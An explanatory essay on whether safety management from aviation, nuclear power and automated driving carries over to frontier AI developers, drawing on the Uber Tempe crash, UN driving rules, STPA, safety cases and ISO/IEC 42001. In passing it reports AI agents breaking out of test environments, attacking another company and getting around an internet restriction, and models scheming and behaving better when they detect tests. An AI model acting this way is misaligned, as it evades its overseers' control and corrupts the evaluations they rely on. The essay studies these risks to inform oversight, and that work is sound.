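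The argument about expertise holds up well. INPO's teams know what a well-run control room looks like because many of their members have worked in one. The offshore regulator eventually made the oil industry's own text law instead of writing its own. In aviation, US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have worked together since the late 1990s through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data, agrees on improvements and relies largely on its members to adopt them voluntarily. The FAA credits the team with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 percent in about ten years. As with INPO's figure, other changes may explain part of the drop. During the same period, for instance, the FAA required airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

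Keeping the burden light is a less reliable way to make voluntary guidance work. It makes it easier to get companies to join, but it doesn't keep them working at safety afterward. The severe accident guidelines took plants little effort to maintain, yet more than half of the plants had left them out of their regular reviews. INPO demands far more, with two-week visits and embarrassing meetings, and its members have stayed for over 45 years.

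Simpson and colleagues also chose two industries in which unusually powerful regulators backed up voluntary work. The FAA can ground an airline and the NRC can close a reactor, so companies had good reason to cooperate before the regulator stepped in. A study of chemicals and offshore oil might have been much more pessimistic. The Frontier Model Forum could copy INPO's visits and grades fairly cheaply. But a developer needs no licence to train a model, so a member that disliked its grade could leave the forum and keep training models.

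## Do safety management models carry over to AI developers?

Automated driving is the one AI field where regulators have tried both voluntary safety reports and compulsory safety management. Like frontier developers, self-driving car companies test software that learns from data and makes unforeseen mistakes. They also test it on public roads, where a failure can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

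### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

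The software determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms. Even then, it would not brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't prevent. The company relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it.

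The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

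Uber's group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations also managed safety but had no experience in it. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, but the software didn't allow for jaywalkers.

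Uber had also removed two safeguards. It switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during tests because their radar might interfere with its own. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, after a new tablet had simplified their work, which let it run more cars. Each decision had a sensible reason, but together they left one operator as the last safeguard. A safety management system would have required Uber to assess each change before making it, including what would happen if the operator looked away. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, so it could have kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

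Federal guidance had little effect on any of this. In 2017 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued voluntary guidance that listed 12 safety topics for developers to cover in their self-assessments. Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash. When the NTSB finished its investigation a year later, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA published no evaluation of the self-assessments, and its guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring drivers was "reasonable and appropriate".

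The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the reports and judge whether each developer had adequate safeguards. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, and asked Arizona to have experts review a developer's risk plan before granting a permit.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information, and it considered the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. The lack of consensus was a good reason not to set a pass mark, but a weaker reason not to require the reports, because the NTSB had already accepted that good measures might not exist and had asked for an overall judgement instead.

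The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the benefit of the voluntary reports as very limited, because many lack meaningful safety or technical information. The agency closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought the group. The NTSB goes too far in claiming that a safety management system would have addressed all the issues that presented a safety risk. Uber had already banned phones, installed cameras in its cars and caught 18 operators breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018. A safety management system would have required someone to ask what those 18 cases meant, but that person could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

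Uber expected to need four to five years to put its safety management system fully in place. A frontier AI developer that took as long would have gone through several generations of models by the time it finished.

### The UN rules of 2026

Governments have since moved towards compulsory safety management for automated driving. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. It must also show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. Once the cars are in use, it must monitor their performance, report the results and make sure the cars record safety data.

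The rules also require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must support this with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). People can disagree about what a competent driver would do, but regulators know roughly how often human drivers crash. Nobody has a similar baseline for judging a general-purpose model, which does thousands of different tasks.

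Regulators of automated vehicles put more weight on a manufacturer's procedures than on a fixed driving test. According to a summary of the March 2026 negotiations published on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already required manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the risk is reasonable, citing the complexity of the systems. Frontier models are at least as complex, so the same reasoning applies to them.

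Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs indicates that an assessor would check a manufacturer's safety policy for a governance structure, recognition of risks throughout the system's life, evidence of commitment and a description of how the company involves its staff in safety. A company could satisfy most of this with well-written documents, so the assessment's value depends largely on how far assessors look beyond them.

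The rules don't yet provide evidence on whether this approach prevents crashes. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. The later date fits better with the roughly six months that countries normally get to object to a new UN vehicle regulation. The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, and American developers won't have to follow the rules until the US government adopts them.

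Officials are already revising safety management models. On 2 October the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. AI developers face a similar problem, because one faulty update can reach every user of a model at once.

### Which elements carry over?

A frontier developer could copy some parts of a safety management system almost unchanged, but other parts depend on knowledge that people have about aviation and don't have about AI.

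| Element | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named executive | Yes, as it is | The job doesn't depend on the technology |
| Hazard identification | With changes | Models can have abilities that nobody designed |
| Risk acceptance | The signature does; the standard has no basis | Nobody has agreed what level of risk is tolerable |
| Change management | With changes | A model's abilities can shift without a planned change |
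| Incident reporting | Yes, once companies define an incident | Developers may not notice an incident themselves |
| Audit | Yes for procedures, only partly for results | Auditors can't yet verify many safety claims |
| Safety culture | The aim does; measures are weak | Written policies reveal little about behaviour |

**Named executive.** A company can give one person final responsibility without solving any scientific problem. OpenAI's chief executive already has most of this role. The only change needed is that the executive must control computing power as well as money and staff, because safety tests compete with training for the same machines. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends an owner for each risk, board oversight of senior management and an independent audit function. Risk owners are useful, but they can't replace the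 accountable executive, because the owner of the hacking risk, for example, may have no authority to delay a model.

To identify hazards, airlines start from decades of accident reports. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to start from published lists of AI risks and to exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Developers would then let testers look for unlisted dangers, and work out step by step how each could cause harm. For example, a developer may have removed dangerous biology from a model's training data, but if the model can take in very long documents, a user can paste the missing knowledge into a conversation.

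Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is another way to find hazards. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, such as stopping a test, they ask four questions:

- Could it be dangerous not to do this?
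- Could it be dangerous to do it?
- Could someone do it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it last too long or end too soon?

Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen. STPA suits AI because it doesn't require failure rates and can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed. In the Uber crash, the software waited for the operator as its engineers had intended. But STPA doesn't rank the hazards it finds, so a team can end up with hundreds and no way to prioritize them.

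Developers also need to decide how serious a possible harm must be before they track it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a definition from earlier AI research that counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is that large. A developer that used such a threshold might not have tracked a break-in at another company.

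**Risk acceptance.** AI developers can easily adopt the practice of signing off on risk, but the standard for how much risk is acceptable is harder to carry over. For comparison, Campos and colleagues cite the FAA's standard, which allows a catastrophic failure condition less than once per billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flying (1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). As an illustration, they offer a possible AI equivalent of no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A power company might consider 10 percent far too high.

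Campos and colleagues would translate a tolerance like this into pairs of thresholds, one for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for protection, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. If the model exceeded the danger threshold and its safeguards didn't meet the matching protection threshold, development would have to stop. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do, and that developers should publish their own in the meantime.

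British safety law partly avoids the need for a numerical risk limit. A company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this principle for AI because multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't work for human extinction. If the severity is effectively infinite, even a tiny probability produces an infinite risk. But British regulators combine the principle with an upper limit, above which they normally won't accept a risk whatever it costs to reduce. AI has no such limit, so a company could reduce a risk as far as reasonably practicable and still leave it higher than the public would accept.

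Under change management, an airline assesses a change before making it, but an AI developer may discover only after training that a model can do something new. A rule for AI therefore has to cover discovered changes as well as planned ones. A better score on a hacking test should trigger a new assessment, and so should giving an old model a new tool. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can do most of the preparation before the final training run, including setting its thresholds and predicting which safeguards it will need. Only the measurements and the search for unexpected dangers have to wait for the trained model. This would keep delays short, but only if the predictions are roughly right.

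**Incident reporting.** Confidential reporting should work as well at an AI company as at an airline. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop. But incidents are harder to notice at AI companies. A pilot knows when an engine has failed, whereas OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Developers could follow the example of the data recorders in the UN driving rules and keep complete logs of what agents do in tests, stored where the agents can't reach them. They would also have to keep some details confidential, since a full account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it.

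Without special knowledge of neural networks, an auditor can check whether a developer logged a recommendation, gave it to the right person and carried out the decision. It's much harder to confirm that a safeguard would stop a determined attacker or that a model has no hidden dangerous ability. An audit opinion should therefore distinguish between following the procedure and achieving the result.

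**Safety culture.** Uber had a drug-testing policy, but the operator in the crash was never tested, either before or after the crash. The NTSB counted this as a sign of poor safety culture even though drugs played no part in her behaviour. An AI company can be judged the same way, by comparing what its policies require with what its staff do. Surveys can help, but employees who fear for their jobs may not answer frankly. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees shows how differently managers and staff can see the same company.

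### One recommendation at an AI company

Suppose a government tester recommends that an AI developer run all hacking tests in an environment with no internet connection. The developer may lawfully decline. It decides to handle the advice much as an airline would handle a safety alert.

The director of safety logs the recommendation and assigns it to the head of testing, who has ten working days to respond. Engineers check whether it is relevant by listing every place where tests run, including contractors' platforms, and trying to contact an outside server from each. Reading the documentation wouldn't be enough because it might not reveal misconfigured tests, to which Anthropic attributed its own break-ins. The evidence at this stage is good because each attempt has a clear result and someone outside the testing team can repeat it.

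Next, the team uses STPA to look for hazards. It considers how stopping a test could go wrong. The monitoring staff might not stop an agent because they don't see it leave. They might stop it too late because it left at night, or stop one agent while hundreds of others carry on. The team also considers how opening the connection could go wrong. An engineer might open it to download software and forget to close it. The team can use each of these failures to identify a safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown that covers all agents. The analysis gives the company enough to start work, though nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete.

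The evidence is too weak for the team to estimate the risk. The expected number of break-ins per year is N × a × f, where N is the number of tests per year, a is the share of tests in which a model tries to get out, and f is the share of those attempts that succeed. If the company runs 1,000 tests a year and models try to get out in 2 percent of them, it should expect 20 attempts a year. To keep the expected number of break-ins to one every ten years, it must limit f to 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.5 percent. If the next model tries in 20 percent of tests, the limit falls to 0.05 percent. Campos and colleagues have this kind of paired threshold in mind, in which a more dangerous model needs stronger protection.

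The company knows N but has only a rough idea of a and f. The known incidents of 2026 show that models can break out, but outsiders don't know how many tests passed without trouble. A rate measured on last year's model may not apply to the next one. The formula also gives equal weight to a harmless visit to a website and an attack on a hospital. The team should record a range and a source for each figure instead of putting a single score in a matrix.

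The head of testing has three realistic options. The company could adopt the advice by disconnecting the tests from the internet and copying the software they need onto its own machines. It could adapt the advice by allowing connections only to approved addresses. Or it could decline the advice, keep the connection and monitor it. In September 2026, an agent at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access, which counts against relying on an address filter.

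Disconnecting the tests from the internet also has safety drawbacks. A model may be much better at hacking when it can look things up, so an isolated test could make it seem less dangerous than it is. An obviously artificial environment might also make it easier for the model to tell that it is being tested. The evidence is too weak to estimate the size of either effect. The developer could reduce the problem by copying part of the internet into the sealed environment, but this would take longer and cost more.

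The accountable executive then has to accept or refuse the residual risk. There is no accepted standard for this decision, and the company chose its own limit of one break-in every ten years. The executive can still make a reasonable decision, because isolation is fairly cheap, the company can reverse it, and strangers would bear much of the harm from a break-in. The same reasoning would be far less useful if the tester had recommended abandoning a model worth billions of dollars, because that decision would depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

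Before closing the entry, the company has to check that the isolation works. If it had chosen a filter, an independent team could have tried to get past it. When every attempt fails, a common statistical rule puts the 95 percent upper limit on the filter's failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of attempts. The team would need about 600 failed attempts to support a limit of 0.5 percent, and about 6,000 to support 0.05 percent. The evidence for the filter would still be weak, because it would apply only to the kinds of attack the team had tried.

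Physical disconnection is much easier to check than a safeguard that depends on how a model behaves, because an inspector can confirm that a machine has no network cable or wireless card. When the evidence about a model is poor, a developer has good reason to prefer a safeguard that an inspector can verify, even if it's less convenient.

The developer adopts the recommendation and will add the copied internet later. It sends the tester its reasons and a timetable. It gives every exception an expiry date and reopens the entry when it trains a more capable model. The developer's answer applies only to the models it has assessed, whereas an airline can sometimes close an alert permanently.

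### The case for and against copying other industries

Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers have ignored the mature field of risk management without justifying it. They cite a review that found that risk management in most industries shares five steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment and monitoring. They write that developers' safety frameworks generally fail to define a tolerable level of risk, measure risks or look for them systematically. Without a fixed tolerance, a company can let the risk rise a little with each model and never reach a point where it has to stop.

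The argument is persuasive about duties. Uber didn't need to estimate the probability of an accident to know that someone should watch the recordings of its operators. It is weaker for the risk calculations other industries use. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by combining failure rates observed over years for pumps, valves and other parts. Frontier models have a short history and few documented accidents. Campos and colleagues would fill some gaps by surveying experts, for example on which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of success by ten percentage points. Expert estimates may well be better than nothing, but few experts have a checkable record of such forecasts.

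People who deliberately misuse models create another problem because they look for weaknesses. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, both should fail once in 10,000. An attacker who discovers one trick that defeats both can make them fail together every time. Partly for this reason, safety engineers have long treated protection against accidents and protection against attackers as separate fields. Feakins and colleagues note that attempts to combine the two fields have met practical difficulties. AI developers can't treat them separately, since a model might cause harm by accident, at a criminal's request or through its own attempt to get around a safeguard.

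An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem with no close counterpart in aviation. Feakins and colleagues cite, as an example of risk reduction, work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But the same research found that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, so the true improvement outside tests could be smaller. AI developers therefore can't yet rely on such a measurement the way engineers can usually rely on a measured reduction in cracks.

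Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent for AI models that might behave differently during tests. The cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, which investigators discovered by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor models in normal use, so the continuous monitoring required by the UN driving rules may be more useful to them than another laboratory test. However, monitoring comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

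### The dispute over safety cases

Many AI researchers hope to deal with uncertain evidence by requiring a safety case, in which the developer must argue that a model is safe enough. Marie Buhl and colleagues made an influential proposal for safety cases in 2024. They noted that nuclear power, aviation and other industries already used them, but acknowledged that nobody was sure what one for frontier AI would look like.

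In a simple safety case, a developer might claim that its model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer would divide the claim into types of attack, test the model on each and explain why the tests are hard enough. A critic could challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that criminals wouldn't have better tools than the testers. A safety case is more useful than a list of scores because the developer has to explain what the scores are supposed to prove. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

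Feakins and colleagues, two safety engineers and a legal scholar at the University of York, say that this work uses the name of the method without enough of its substance. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about justifying a finished model just before its release, whereas engineers in established industries start a safety case at the beginning of a design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they passed the final tests.

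They also find faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. They object to separate safety cases for stages such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They also disagree with a suggestion that a company's organisation and training culture matter mainly for less capable systems, arguing that a more capable model makes a careful organisation more important.

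In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training runs as well. This could partly address the complaint about timing if staff write the case early enough to change how they train the model. A case finished after they have booked the computers and announced the schedule would have much less influence.

The comparison with aircraft engines is also limited because engineers understand the materials well enough to know how a thicker blade will change an engine, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour and so rely on tests at the end. Starting the safety case earlier will create a record of their decisions and may expose careless ones, but it won't explain how training affects behaviour. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a better argument, covering biological and similar weapons and a model that deceives its developers.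 They draw its evidence from published research and don't apply it to a real model, so it demonstrates the format of such an argument more than its result.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth having. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that they are bad for how people think, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. They accept that a poor one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what managers had already decided.

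On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the previous year. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

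The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The customer's managers and their independent adviser missed the problem. The process had an author, an adviser and an approver, roles that many proposals for AI also include, but none of the three did the job properly.

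An AI developer could make the same mistake by arguing that a model is safe because millions of people have used it for months without a disaster. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that concentrated on the main dangers, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to change how people approached them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that idea. A new name would probably have achieved little unless someone had also been willing to reopen the aircraft's hazard list. A better precaution for a frontier developer would be to give a separate team the time, access and authority to try to prove the safety case wrong before the executive signs it.

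### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can already have an outsider check part of its safety management through certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers the company's management system rather than any particular model. Under the standard, top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must assess AI risks and the possible effects on people and society, decide how to treat the risks, audit itself and correct its failures.

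The standard lists safeguards in an annex. A company doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it must write a "statement of applicability" explaining which it included or left out, and why. This is close to the recorded decision that aviation alerts lack. The company could use the same format for advice from METR or a government tester, although the standard doesn't specifically require it to respond to either.

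To certify a company, auditors normally examine its documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. Auditors check only samples of the work, so they can miss a failure. The company pays the auditors and helps define the certificate's scope, which might include everything the company does or might cover its commercial services but leave out experimental training.

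The standard doesn't set a tolerable level of risk or prescribe tests for hacking, biological weapons or deception. The company chooses its own criteria, within the standard's general requirements. A certifier can find that the company applied its criteria consistently, but can't tell it that a model is too dangerous to release. The UN driving rules go further, because an authority that applies them can refuse to approve a vehicle.

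Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The gap in its biological-weapons filters on contractors' platforms lasted until April 2026, the month of its models' first break-in. A management audit doesn't test every filter and network connection, so these problems don't prove that the certifier was careless. A customer who wants to know whether a certificate covers a developer's hacking tests has to read the certificate's scope and ask what the auditors examined.
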